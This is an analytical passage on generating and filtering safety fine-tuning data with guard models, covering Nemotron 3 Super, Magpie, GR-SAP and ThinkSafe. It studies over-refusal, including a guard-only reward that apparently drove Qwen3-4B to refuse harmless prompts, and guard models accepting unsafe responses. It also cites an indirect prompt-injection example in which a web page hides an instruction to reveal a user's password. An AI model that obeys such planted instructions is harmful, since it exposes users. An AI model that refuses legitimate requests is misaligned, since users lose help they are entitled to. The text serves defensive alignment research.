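*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) adds a decision about each prompt before anything is generated. The steps are as follows.

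1. **Collect prompts.** NVIDIA keeps the core of the earlier collection and adds synthetic prompts designed to elicit over-refusal, demographic bias and the reproduction of copyrighted text. It also adds newer jailbreaks such as indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in a document that the model will read.
2. **Choose a response mode.** Small classifiers look for signs of self-harm risk, demographic targeting or hidden instructions. The pipeline combines their predictions with the prompt's metadata and harm category to choose a mode. The model may have to offer support such as helpline information, refuse with a brief explanation, or answer the harmless part of a request and ignore the malicious part.
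3. **Write a reasoning trace.** A short trace identifies why the request may be unsafe and what limits apply to the response.
4. **Write the response.** The generating model works from the trace and follows the chosen mode.
5. **Filter.** A content-moderation classifier removes any response that it flags as unsafe.

The partial answer is useful for prompt injection. When a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a hidden instruction to reveal the user's password, the better training example summarizes the page and ignores the instruction. A refusal would deny the user the summary because of something the attacker did.

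Choosing the mode first also helps with needless refusals, which a final harm filter doesn't catch. In NVIDIA's sequence, the mode classifier determines whether to refuse, and the developer can test it separately. But if it assigns a harmless prompt to the refusal mode, the generating model will write a refusal that will pass the guard model's check.

The description mentions responses but not reasoning traces, so it is unclear whether the final classifier also checks the traces. Jiang and colleagues found that R1 models often produced answers that Llama Guard judged safe after traces that it judged unsafe. NVIDIA's traces should be safer because the pipeline generates them specifically to reflect on the prompt's risks, but checking only the response would not confirm this.

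In the model card for Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA (2026) identifies a guard model that it used to exclude potentially harmful data from training. NVIDIA built the guard model by training Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, on Nemotron Content Safety v2. NVIDIA does not state in the card whether it used this guard model in the last step of the SFT pipeline, though it is the obvious candidate.

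If the guard model did make that final check, it was judging responses to prompts from its own training dataset, Nemotron Content Safety v2. It would probably do well on those prompts, but it would share the dataset's gaps, because a kind of harm missing from the dataset would be missing from many of the prompts and from the guard model's training. The newly written prompts in Nemotron 3 Super reduce this problem for the subjects they cover.

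NVIDIA does not report the guard model's error rates on the safety data or the share of responses it removed. The card lists the sizes of the safety datasets as undisclosed. By contrast, the Apertus team, which released a fully open Swiss model in 2025, compared several classifiers on volunteer-labeled examples before choosing one. With a few hundred such labels, a developer can estimate false positives on the data being filtered, which cannot be done with a public benchmark.

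Some of NVIDIA's other filters are much cruder. An audit of synthetic data for Nemotron 3 Nano found that some of the models generating it occasionally sided with particular political entities or promoted nationalistic narratives. NVIDIA removed every example that matched patterns such as "our values" or "our nation/party". These patterns can match a company's mission statement as well as propaganda, but searching 18 million examples for them takes little compute. NVIDIA applied this filter to every subject area but mentions the content-safety classifier only for the safety subset.

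For the ordinary chat data in Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA took prompts from WildChat and LMSYS, two collections of real conversations, and had open models write new responses. Such collections can contain harmful requests that nobody has labeled as safety data. *Nemotron 3 Nano* lists filters for malformed examples, repetition and political slant, which apply to all data. The newer model card makes the broader claim that a guard model excluded harmful data from training, but it gives no breakdown by subject.

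Nemotron 3 Super came out in March 2026. NVIDIA (2026) released a newer model, Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, in August.

### Magpie: clean data without a safety filter

NVIDIA's safety datasets start from prompts chosen because they were harmful. Most synthetic data does not, and filtering it with a guard model removes much less.

In *MAGPIE*, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) had chat models write both the prompts and the responses. A chat model receives each message between markers that show who is speaking. The team gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a question that a user might ask. They then gave it the question in the usual way and recorded the response. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 produced 3 million pairs, called Magpie-Air, and the 70-billion-parameter version produced 1 million, called Magpie-Pro.

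The Magpie team ran Llama Guard 2 over the Magpie-Air and Magpie-Pro datasets and found that less than 1 percent of each was potentially harmful. The harm categories add up to about 0.87 percent of Magpie-Air, or roughly 26,000 examples, and 0.65 percent of Magpie-Pro, or roughly 6,500 examples.

| Llama Guard 2 category | Magpie-Air | Magpie-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized advice | 0.636% | 0.446% |
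| Non-violent crimes | 0.073% | 0.049% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 0.038% | 0.014% |
| Intellectual property | 0.026% | 0.074% |
| Privacy | 0.022% | 0.015% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.002% | 0.004% |
| All remaining categories | 0.076% | 0.051% |

About 70 percent of the flags in each dataset are for specialized advice, which covers financial, medical and legal advice as well as claims that something dangerous is safe. Many of these are probably false positives, like the medical advice that Djuhera and colleagues found among the same guard model's flags in other SFT data. Errors alone could also explain the total, since a guard model with a false positive rate of 0.9 percent would flag about this much of Magpie-Air even if every example were safe.

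The low rate is unsurprising because Llama 3 had already been through safety training and over half of the tasks in Magpie-Pro are requests for information. The result is therefore weak evidence of how many unsafe responses a model would give to a set of jailbreaks.

Xu and colleagues offer eight measures for filtering examples, including length, difficulty, similarity to other examples and a reward model's score for the response, but safety is not one of them. They suggest using the reward score to remove poor responses "such as repetitions or refusals". This makes sense for general helpfulness, but it can also remove refusals of harmful prompts, which a guard model would have kept.

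The team also compared a model trained on 300,000 filtered Magpie-Pro examples with Meta's own Llama 3 8B chat model.

| Share of prompts refused | Meta's chat model | Magpie-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 93% | 80% |
| Requests for misuse | 85% | 80% |
| Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 54% | 52% |

The Magpie-trained model refused fewer harmful prompts than Meta's model and was only slightly better at answering harmless ones. Training data can therefore produce a chat model that is easier to misuse than Meta's even when a guard model classifies over 99 percent of that data as safe. The comparison does not show that the missing refusals caused the difference, because Meta's model also had more than 10 million training examples and a further stage of preference training.

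### Deleting, rewriting or refusing

When a guard model flags a response, the developer can delete the example, rewrite the response to be safe but still helpful, or replace it with a refusal.

NVIDIA deletes. Its descriptions mention no second attempt at a prompt whose response fails the final check, so the prompt appears to go too. (Rejection sampling would try the prompt again.)

Rewriting a response keeps the legitimate part of the request. If a novelist asks for a vivid murder scene and the model writes something gruesome, an editor could keep the scene and tone down the gore. Nemotron 3 Super gets a similar result without an editor because its partial-answer mode specifies in advance which part of a request the generating model should answer.

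Replacing a response with a refusal is easier to automate, since a refusal does not have to solve the user's problem. Refusals that explain what is wrong with the specific request should also avoid the trouble BlenderBot 3 had with a single stock reply.

The three options differ most when the guard model is wrong.

| | Correct flag | False positive |
|---|---|---|
| **Delete the example** | The harmful response is gone, but the model gets no example of a good one. | The dataset loses one harmless example. |
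| **Rewrite the response** | The model learns a safe way to help. | A good answer changes, perhaps for the worse. |
| **Replace it with a refusal** | The model learns to refuse the request. | The model learns to refuse a harmless request. |

In the previous section's dataset of 100,000 examples, 0.5 percent were unsafe. Deleting every example the guard model flagged removed 2 percent of the harmless data. Replacing every flagged response with a refusal would instead add 1,990 examples of over-refusal and only 450 correct refusals.

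Replacement therefore makes more sense for prompts about harmful subjects, where unsafe responses are more common. If 10 percent of the responses are unsafe and the guard model has the same recall of 90 percent and false positive rate of 2 percent, precision rises from 18 to 83 percent. The real figure would be lower, since guard models wrongly flag more responses on sensitive subjects, but most of the new refusals would be correct.

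### GR-SAP: replacing unsafe responses to protect a model during later training

Fine-tuning a released chat model on a narrow task can weaken its safety training even when the task is harmless. Mixing some of the model's original safety data into the new training set would help, but developers rarely publish that data. *GR-SAP* (Generative Replay for Safety Alignment Preservation; Fang, Zhou and Chen, 2026) has the model write substitute data.

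As in Magpie, the chat model first writes prompts and then responds to them, but here a template steers it toward chosen safety subjects. Three filters clean up the prompts. The first removes those with very low or very high perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text, because such prompts tend to be trivial or garbled. The second removes near-duplicates, and the third removes prompts that have little to do with the chosen subjects.

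A guard model then checks the responses and typically flags less than 10 percent of them. Fang and colleagues revise the flagged responses into refusals and keep the prompts. They call these prompts "difficult" and those that already got a safe response "easy."

The safety examples then go into the new training set. In the main experiments they make up 10 percent of it, split evenly between difficult and easy examples if there are enough difficult ones. A developer building a set of 10,000 examples would use 9,000 from the task, 500 easy safety examples and 500 difficult ones. If 8 percent of the model's raw responses were unsafe, the model would have to generate about 6,250 prompts and responses to produce 500 difficult examples. A random draw of 1,000 safety examples would contain about 80 difficult ones.

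Fine-tuning minimizes the loss on the task plus a weighted loss on the safety data:

total loss = task loss + λ × safety loss, with λ = r / (1 − r),

where r is the share of safety examples. At r = 0.1, λ is 1/9.

Fang and colleagues argue that the synthetic data can stand in for the original because the difference between the two has only two parts:

D(original ‖ synthetic) = D(original prompts ‖ synthetic prompts) + average D(original responses ‖ model's responses).

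D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first part should be small if the model writes prompts like those it was trained on. The second should be small because the model learned to imitate the original responses. But the argument applies to the model's own responses, and GR-SAP deliberately changes the unsafe ones. The argument can therefore explain how the method preserves a model's safety, but not how it might improve it. Fang and colleagues point to the difficult cases, where the model still had something to learn, to explain the improvement.

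Fang and colleagues tested four chat models on five tasks: two sets of math problems, sentence completion, pronoun resolution and medical questions. After fine-tuning, each model responded to harmful prompts from four safety datasets, and WildGuard classified the responses. The table gives the average harmful-response rate across the five tasks. Aegis and BeaverTails are public safety datasets that they mixed in at the same 10 percent for comparison.

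| Model | Task data only | With Aegis | With BeaverTails | With GR-SAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.95% | 2.53% | 14.01% | 0.50% |
| Llama 3 | 6.28% | 3.62% | 31.60% | 0.58% |
| Qwen2.5 | 16.41% | 11.78% | 42.21% | 10.70% |
| Mistral | 45.54% | 12.81% | 43.42% | 13.68% |

GR-SAP lowered the harmful-response rate for every model, and the effect was especially clear during Llama 3's training. On WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, Llama 3's rate was 10.5 percent before fine-tuning and rose to 22.9 percent after 7,000 steps on task data alone. With GR-SAP, it fell below 1 percent by step 3,000 of training on grade-school mathematics. The model was then safer than before fine-tuning, which fits the explanation about difficult cases.

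The advantage over public safety data is less consistent. Aegis did slightly better than GR-SAP on Mistral, and GR-SAP's lead on Qwen2.5 was only about one percentage point. OLMo 2 is the only one of the four models with published safety data, so it is the only one on which the synthetic examples can be compared with the originals. The synthetic examples matched the originals, with a harmful-response rate of 0.50 percent against 0.60 percent, but the rate was below 1 percent without any safety data, so neither dataset could improve it much.

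Task performance usually fell by less than one percentage point. The exception was Mistral, whose accuracy fell from 82.4 to 73.1 percent on pronoun resolution and from 56.9 to 52.7 percent on medical questions. These are large losses for anyone trying to improve the model at those tasks.

A bigger gap in the evidence concerns over-refusal. Fang and colleagues measured task accuracy and harmful responses, neither of which would show whether a model had begun to refuse reasonable requests. Their example of a difficult case suggests this could happen. Llama 3 wrote a request to describe a murder scene "in vivid detail" for a crime novel and then agreed to help. They treat the agreement as a failure of safety training, but many published novels contain such scenes. If GR-SAP turns many cases like this into refusals, some of the improvement in the table would come from over-refusal.

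### How much the filter helps

The benefit of filtering depends on whether unsafe examples in fine-tuning data do harm, and on whether a guard model at the end of a pipeline removes enough of them to reduce that harm.

There is fairly good evidence that harmful examples in fine-tuning data make a model more harmful. *Safety-Aware Fine-Tuning* (Choi, Du and Li, 2024) mixed such examples into otherwise ordinary data and found that the trained model became more harmful as their share rose. Like filtering with a guard model, the paper's method removes suspect examples, but it identifies them from a language model's internal representations.

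In *GR-SAP*, BeaverTails examples made up only a tenth of the training mix but raised Llama 3's harmful-response rate from 6.28 to 31.60 percent. A developer who adds a public dataset because it is labeled as safety data can evidently make a model much less safe. Fang and colleagues criticize open safety datasets for weak verification and limited breadth.

Aegis is a milder cautionary example, but it is relevant to NVIDIA's pipeline, which uses the same collection under its later name, Nemotron Content Safety v2. When Fang and colleagues trained four models on its prompts and responses, three became safer but OLMo 2 became less safe. NVIDIA takes only prompts from the collection and generates new responses, which avoids any flaws in the original responses.

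Answering the second question requires an ablation, an experiment that removes one step and leaves everything else the same. To test filtering with a guard model, developers would train the same model twice on responses from the same pipeline, once with the flagged responses removed and once with them left in. NVIDIA reports no such experiment in its descriptions of the safety data for Nemotron Nano 2, Nemotron 3 Nano or Nemotron 3 Super. Readers can't infer the answer from how safe the finished models are, because other training steps can also affect safety. Nemotron 3 Super, for instance, also went through reinforcement learning with one environment to reduce over-refusal and another to improve resistance to jailbreaks.

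In *GR-SAP*, Fang and colleagues found that revising the responses flagged by the guard model made the trained model safer than excluding them did. This favors revising, at least when safety is measured only by the harmful-response rate. Revising probably works better partly because it keeps the prompts that the model was still getting wrong.

The benefit of a final filter probably varies a great deal between pipelines. Safety examples are a tenth of the training set in GR-SAP, so if 8 percent of them were unsafe and stayed in, the unsafe ones would make up 1 in 125 training examples. Nemotron Nano 2 had about 2,000 safety examples in 11.5 million. If 8 percent of those had been unsafe, they would have made up only about 1 in 72,000 training examples, and the safety prompting had presumably made such responses rarer still. A filter could therefore matter a great deal for GR-SAP but have no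 measurable effect for Nemotron Nano 2. Even so, a guard model can check 2,000 responses in very little time, so NVIDIA's choice to run one is reasonable even without an ablation to support it.

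## Rejection sampling with a guard model as the acceptance test

Rejection sampling retries a prompt when a response fails the guard model's check. It requires only a list of prompts, a guard model and the model the developer wants to make safer.

### The algorithm

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes standard rejection sampling, which ranks responses with a reward model, as Llama 2's developers did. A guard model replaces this ranking with a pass-or-fail test.

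1. **Collect prompts**, both harmful and harmless.
2. **Sample.** The model writes up to K responses to each prompt, with enough randomness that the responses differ.
3. **Test.** The guard model reads each response together with its prompt and labels it safe or unsafe.
4. **Select.** The developer keeps one accepted response per prompt, chosen at random, so that prompts with many accepted responses don't dominate the data.
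5. **Fine-tune** the starting model on the selected pairs.

According to the textbook, the practical details, including which prompts to use, are poorly documented in the literature. Developers also have to choose K and decide what to do with a prompt when all K responses fail.

### The accepted distribution

Let π(y|x) be the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x. Let φ(x,y) be 1 if the guard model accepts the response and 0 if it doesn't. The acceptance rate α(x) is the total probability of all the responses that pass, and the accepted responses follow the distribution

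π⁺(y|x) = π(y|x) φ(x,y) / α(x).

The filter sets the probability of every rejected response to zero and scales up the others until they add up to 1. It does not change the odds between two accepted responses. Suppose a model usually complies with a certain harmful prompt, and the guard model makes no mistakes:

| Response | Before filtering (π) | After filtering (π⁺) |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 90% | 0% |
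| Brief refusal | 6% | 60% |
| Refusal with an explanation | 3% | 30% |
| Safe alternative | 1% | 10% |

Brief refusals are twice as common as explained ones both before and after filtering.

Here each draw passes with probability α = 0.1, so one acceptance takes 1/α = 10 draws on average. The chance that at least one of K draws passes is 1 − (1 − α)^K, which is 41 percent for five draws. For a harder prompt with an α of 0.01, one acceptance takes 100 draws on average, and five draws produce an acceptance only 5 percent of the time. Most of the computation therefore goes to hard prompts, and a low limit on K excludes most of them.

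### Why the model's own responses change it least

A developer could also take safe responses from a stronger model or from people. The argument for using the model's own responses is that they require the smallest change to it, which should help preserve its other abilities.

The argument measures change with the KL divergence, which compares a target distribution r with the model's distribution π. Draw responses from r, work out how many times likelier each one is under r than under π, and average the logarithms of these ratios:

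KL(r ‖ π) = Σ r(y|x) log [r(y|x) / π(y|x)].

The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. It is large if r often produces responses that the model almost never writes.

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *THINKSAFE*, prove a lemma about every distribution r that contains only accepted responses:

KL(r ‖ π) = −log α(x) + KL(r ‖ π⁺).

The proof uses the fact that π = απ⁺ on accepted responses. Substituting this into the definition of KL divergence gives KL(r ‖ π) = −log α + KL(r ‖ π⁺). The first term is the same for every r, and the second is never negative and is zero only when r = π⁺. The model's own filtered distribution is therefore the closest to the original model among distributions over accepted responses.

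In the example above, π⁺ has a divergence of −log 0.1, or about 2.3. A teacher model that always gave an explained refusal would have a divergence of −log 0.03, or about 3.5. The extra 1.2 comes from the teacher's preference for one kind of refusal, which the student would have to learn in addition to learning to refuse.

On harmless prompts, α is usually close to 1 and the divergence is close to zero. Lee and colleagues also show that filtering changes the average of any score between 0 and 1, such as the share of correct answers, by at most 1 − α. If 99 percent of responses to harmless prompts pass, accuracy in the training data differs from the model's accuracy by at most one percentage point.

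But the lemma covers only the training data, and fine-tuning on a limited number of examples may still damage the model. The lemma also holds whether or not the guard model's verdicts are correct. If the guard model accepts some unsafe responses, π⁺ contains them and is still the closest distribution.

### ThinkSafe

Reasoning models often become less safe when developers train them to solve hard problems. Lee and colleagues designed ThinkSafe to restore that safety. Such a model may comply with most harmful prompts, so plain rejection sampling would be slow. ThinkSafe raises the acceptance rate by adding an instruction before each harmful prompt: "The following prompt is harmful. You should refuse to answer the prompt."

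Given a harmful prompt with an added instruction, the model reasons about the request and writes a refusal. Llama Guard 3 checks the result, and accepted responses go into the training set without the instruction, so the model learns to refuse when it sees only the harmful prompt. Harmless prompts get no instruction. The model writes one response to each prompt, and prompts whose responses fail are removed.

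The instruction works only if the model can already recognize harm and refuse. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail on a base model with no safety training.

Llama Guard 3 rejected few of the steered responses to harmful prompts. It rejected 4.84 percent of those from the smallest Qwen3 model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, and 0.16 percent of those from the 8-billion-parameter version. The highest rejection rate was 12.86 percent, for the smallest of the DeepSeek-R1-Distill models (smaller models that DeepSeek trained on the outputs of R1).

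The instruction also changes which refusals the model writes, so the accepted responses no longer follow π⁺ exactly. Suppose that in the example above the instruction raised α from 0.1 to 0.95 and made the accepted responses 40 percent brief refusals, 50 percent explained refusals and 10 percent safe alternatives. Each accepted response would take about 1.05 draws on average instead of 10, and the extra divergence would be about 0.09, compared with 1.2 for the teacher.

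For the whole dataset, the teacher's average divergence minus ThinkSafe's is

(1 − h)G_b + hG_h − hH,

where h is the share of harmful prompts, G_b and G_h are the teacher's extra divergence on harmless and harmful prompts, and H is the extra divergence that the instruction causes. ThinkSafe stays closer to the original model as long as the instruction distorts its refusals less than the teacher's style distorts everything else.

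Lee and colleagues measured the perplexity of the training responses under the original model instead of measuring these quantities directly. With the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, perplexity was 1.55 on ThinkSafe's data and 7.35 on STAR-1, a dataset written by a larger model. This fits the theory, but perplexity is also low when responses are all alike, as refusals often are.

Seven models were trained on prompts from the SafeChain dataset. The table gives the rate of harmful responses to HarmBench's standard set of harmful requests, the rate of over-refusal on the harmless prompts in XSTest, and average accuracy on four math and science tests.

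| Model | Harmful responses | Over-refusal | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 68.44% → 40.37% | 5.2% → 6.4% | 44.95% → 43.97% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 52.66% → 28.74% | 1.2% → 2.0% | 64.87% → 64.39% |
| Qwen3-4B | 38.21% → 9.63% | 0.8% → 2.8% | 74.47% → 77.18% |
| Qwen3-8B | 35.05% → 9.14% | 0.4% → 1.2% | 76.08% → 78.42% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.28% → 52.99% | 0.0% → 1.2% | 53.77% → 57.30% |
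| R1-Distill-7B | 56.98% → 40.20% | 1.2% → 0.4% | 69.18% → 69.61% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.33% → 27.08% | 0.4% → 1.6% | 67.68% → 67.57% |

Every model became safer, with little over-refusal and almost no loss of reasoning ability. The gains on the small models are less impressive than those on Qwen3-4B and 8B, since more than half of R1-Distill-1.5B's responses on HarmBench were still harmful. In additional tests, the rate of harmful responses fell from 29.90 to 6.31 percent for Qwen3-14B and from 35.71 to 10.47 percent for Qwen3-32B.

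Llama Guard 3 also graded the harmful responses in these tests, so the models had trained on the kind of response it accepts. Some of the improvement may come from this overlap.

The wording of the instruction matters more than its position. On Qwen3-0.6B, putting it after the prompt made little difference. Asking the model to evaluate the risks or examine the user's intent before refusing led to more harmful responses.

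The reasoning in the refusals also matters, at least for most models. When Lee and colleagues removed it from the training data and kept only the final refusals, average reasoning accuracy on Qwen3-4B fell from 77.2 to 57.8 percent. They suggest that switching between reasoning on harmless prompts and not reasoning on harmful ones may disrupt the model's usual behavior, though the experiment does not test this explanation.

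The paper does not test rejection sampling without the instruction. Its closest comparison also required all five samples to pass before keeping a prompt, which is a much stricter rule.

López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues (2026), in *Safety for Whom?*, used the ThinkSafe recipe to teach Qwen3-8B to refuse requests for political persuasion. Before training, the model refused 9.47 percent of their test prompts. With a refusal instruction, it wrote an acceptable refusal to about 80 percent of the training prompts on the first try. This suggests that the instruction raises acceptance roughly eightfold, although the two sets of prompts differed.

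It also leaves 19.88 percent of prompts without a refusal, compared with 0.16 percent for the same model in ThinkSafe. The gap is probably partly due to the different tests. López-Ávila and colleagues used WildGuard to check that each response was a refusal, while ThinkSafe used Llama Guard 3 to check only that it was safe. Political persuasion is also not a standard harm category, so the model probably had less training in refusing it. When López-Ávila's team retried the failed prompts with progressively stronger instructions, only 0.20 percent remained.

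Fang and colleagues use a similar instruction in GR-SAP, but only for prompts that have already drawn an unsafe response. Generating and processing the data for one model took about 13 minutes on a single H100 GPU.

### Comparison with a teacher's answers

Training on a stronger model's answers gave uneven results in Lee and colleagues' tests. Training on SafeChain, a dataset meant to make models safer, with responses from the full-size R1, reduced Qwen3-0.6B's reasoning accuracy from 44.95 to 39.86 percent. It also raised Qwen3-4B's harmful-response rate on StrongReject from 8.31 to 41.21 percent. But it improved Qwen3-8B's reasoning slightly more than ThinkSafe did, so a teacher's data does not always damage a model's abilities.

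These datasets differ from ThinkSafe in more than who wrote the answers. STAR-1, for example, has only 1,000 examples, which a language model selected for quality. A cleaner experiment used the refusal instruction to generate data from Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B, and trained each model on the other's data. R1-Distill's combined safety score improved by 14.3 percentage points, but Qwen3's reasoning accuracy fell by 22.6 points. The two models are similar in size, so the loss did not come from training a small model to imitate a much larger one. But R1-Distill-1.5B was the weaker reasoner, so Qwen3 may have learned from worse reasoning.

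ThinkSafe had the best combined safety score on six of the seven models. The exception was R1-Distill-8B, on which STAR-1 was safer:

| R1-Distill-8B | Before training | STAR-1 | ThinkSafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses, HarmBench | 52.33% | 21.26% | 27.08% |
| Harmful responses, StrongReject | 53.99% | 3.51% | 26.52% |
| Harmful responses, WildJailbreak | 49.70% | 17.60% | 21.15% |
| Over-refusal, XSTest | 0.40% | 12.00% | 1.60% |
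| Reasoning accuracy | 67.68% | 64.51% | 67.57% |

The difference is largest on the blatant violations in StrongReject. A developer who cares most about those might reasonably choose STAR-1 and accept more over-refusal and weaker reasoning. The result fits the theory, since the lemma identifies the data that changes a model least, and a very unsafe model may need a larger change.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

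A guard model can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues compared ThinkSafe with GRPO, a common method in which the current model writes a group of responses to each prompt, eight in this case. Each response gets a reward, and its advantage is

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. The updated model then writes new responses for further training, whereas all the data in ThinkSafe comes from the original model.

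The reward was Llama Guard 3's probability that the response was safe, plus a bonus for formatting the reasoning correctly. A penalty kept the model close to its starting point.

The team also tested on-policy self-distillation, in which the model writes a response and a frozen copy of the model, given the refusal instruction, provides the target probabilities for each token. The table gives the results for Qwen3-0.6B. The combined safety score is the average of three harmful-response rates and the over-refusal rate, so lower is better.

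| Method | Hours | Combined safety score | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | – | 48.22% | 44.95% |
| ThinkSafe | 3.05 | 29.65% | 43.97% |
| ThinkSafe with a KL penalty | 3.45 | 26.4% | 45.5% |
| GRPO | 21.3 | 37.0% | 45.7% |
| On-policy self-distillation | 37.2 | 28.9% | 45.7% |

ThinkSafe took a seventh of GRPO's time, including 0.45 hours to generate the data, and produced a safer model with slightly lower reasoning accuracy. The version with a KL penalty, which keeps the model's predictions on harmless prompts close to the original model's, almost matched GRPO's reasoning accuracy.

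This comparison is good evidence that ThinkSafe needs less compute than GRPO, but weaker evidence that rejection sampling is safer than reinforcement learning. GRPO's responses came from the model without the refusal instruction. ThinkSafe and self-distillation both used the instruction and reached similar safety scores, so it may account for much of the safety difference from GRPO. The comparison also covers only the smallest Qwen3 model.

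On its own, GRPO struggles with hard prompts, as rejection sampling does. If α is 0.05, all eight responses fail 66 percent of the time. With a pass-or-fail reward, they would all get the same score, so every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the prompt. The probability score that Lee and colleagues used avoids exact ties, but differences among eight unsafe responses may reflect little more than the guard model's confidence.

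Reinforcement learning can use a safety instruction too. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) add a safety prompt during training because difficult requests might otherwise draw only unsafe responses. They remove it for testing, since people who download an open model may not use one. Their main method randomly changes the model's weights and moves toward the changes that earn higher rewards, but they also give the safety prompt to the GRPO model they use for comparison. A fair test of rejection sampling against reinforcement learning would likewise give both methods a safety prompt.

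### When the guard model is wrong

The guard model's mistakes matter most on hard prompts. Suppose 95 percent of the responses to a prompt are unsafe, and the guard model has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 5 percent. Of 1,000 responses,

- 950 are unsafe, and the guard model misses 10 percent of them, so 95 pass;
- 50 are safe, and the guard model wrongly flags 5 percent of them, so about 47.5 pass.

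About 142.5 responses pass, and 95 of them, or two thirds, are unsafe, even though the guard model classifies about 90 percent of responses correctly.

In general, if u is the share of unsafe responses before the test, r is recall and f is the false positive rate,

unsafe share of accepted responses = u(1 − r) / [u(1 − r) + (1 − u)(1 − f)].

The table applies the formula to the same guard model and different prompts.

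| Unsafe before the test | Acceptance rate (α) | Average draws per acceptance | Unsafe among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90.8% | 1.1 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 52.5% | 1.9 | 9.5% |
| 95% | 14.3% | 7.0 | 66.7% |
| 99% | 10.9% | 9.2 | 91.2% |

This is a strong argument for the refusal instruction that the lemma does not capture. If the instruction lowers the share of unsafe responses from 95 to 5 percent, the unsafe share of the accepted data falls from two thirds to less than 1 percent. The real benefit may be smaller, because the remaining unsafe responses, such as refusals that go on to give the harmful information, could be harder to detect.

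Drawing more responses per prompt changes which prompts enter the dataset, although it does not change the unsafe share of accepted responses for any single prompt. Suppose half of the prompts are like the first row of the table and half are like the third, and the developer keeps one accepted response per prompt. With one draw each, about 10 percent of the dataset is unsafe. With up to 20 draws, nearly all the hard prompts produce an accepted response, and about 33 percent of the dataset is unsafe.

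Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found this pattern in mathematics, where a checker can accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning. They took problems whose first attempt was rejected and grouped them by how many attempts it took to get an accepted solution. Human experts judged 28 percent of the accepted solutions wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35 percent for three or four attempts, and 49 percent for five to eight.

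Extra sampling did not help the trained model either. With two attempts per problem, Llama 3.1 8B trained on 5,246 pairs of accepted and rejected solutions and averaged 21.7 percent on five mathematics tests. With 16 attempts, it trained on 16,241 pairs and averaged 20.7 percent. The difference is small, but three times as much equally good data should have helped. Errors may not be the only cause, since solutions the model rarely writes also require a larger change to learn. For a prompt with an acceptance rate of 1/N, the lemma's −log α equals log N.

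The reasoning behind these percentages also applies to safety guard models, but the percentages themselves do not, because guard models make different mistakes from mathematics checkers. A developer could check this by having people review the responses that passed only after many attempts.

Repeating the procedure would not remove the errors. If the model learned π⁺ perfectly, the guard model would accept all of its new responses, and two thirds of them would still be unsafe for the prompt in the example. Reinforcement learning can make this worse because it keeps rewarding any response the guard model accepts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes experiments with faulty checkers. In one case, the share of accepted answers rose throughout training while the share of correct answers fell, but in another case both shares rose.

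### Picking the highest-scored response

A developer may keep the response with the highest safety score instead of a random one that passes. This is called best-of-N sampling. It helps when there are few samples, but with many it can favor responses that the guard model wrongly scores as safe.

Suppose half of the responses to a prompt are unsafe. Most of these score below every safe response, but the guard model misjudges 1 percent of them so badly that they score above every safe response. These make up only 0.5 percent of all responses. The chance that the highest-scored response is unsafe is

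- 50 percent with one sample,
- 8 percent with 4 samples,
- 5 percent with 10 samples, and
- 39 percent with 100 samples.

A few samples probably include at least one safe response and are unlikely to include an unsafe one that the guard mistakenly scores very highly. With 100 samples, there is a good chance of including such a mistake, which then outscores every safe response. Choosing at random among accepted responses avoids this problem, because a mistake with a very high score is no more likely to be chosen than any other accepted response.

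*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) develops a general theory of this effect. As the number of samples grows, the result depends on whether correct or incorrect responses have more of the very highest scores. If scores follow a bell curve, more samples can make the result worse when the scores of incorrect responses vary widely. The theory also gives a way to estimate when to stop sampling from the scores alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) says that this rise and fall in quality is commonly found with reward models.

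Neither paper tested guard models, but the conditions seem similar. Guard models are often very confident when they are wrong, and a jailbreak can produce unsafe responses in unusual formats that are rare in the guard model's training data. A developer can limit the risk by drawing few samples, or by using the guard model only to accept or reject responses and choosing among the accepted ones by another method.

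### Adding a quality score

Even a perfect guard model doesn't measure whether a response is useful. A one-line refusal passes, and an empty response may too, because neither contains anything harmful. A careful answer to a question about medication or crime is more useful, but it contains more that the guard model could flag.

Choosing at random among accepted responses biases the selection only slightly toward refusals. Suppose a model refuses a harmless but sensitive prompt 10 percent of the time. If the guard model passes every refusal and 80 percent of the answers, refusals make up 12 percent of the accepted responses. But if the developer instead samples eight responses and keeps the one with the highest safety score, and refusals always score highest, 57 percent of the selected responses are refusals.

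The Qwen Team measured a much stronger version of this effect in reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3-4B with a reward of 1 when Qwen3Guard judged both the reasoning and the answer safe, and 0 otherwise. In a second version, they used a hybrid reward based on a helpfulness score, capped at −10 for unsafe responses and −5 for refusals. WildGuard classified the responses, and the table gives the results for the model's non-reasoning mode.

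| Training | Safe responses | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Guard model's verdict only | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Hybrid reward | 98.1% | 5.3% |

The test set had 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 harmless ones. If the refusal rate covers all of them, the model trained only on the guard model's verdict must have refused at least 134 of the harmless prompts, even if it refused every harmful one. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those could have missed the unnecessary refusals.

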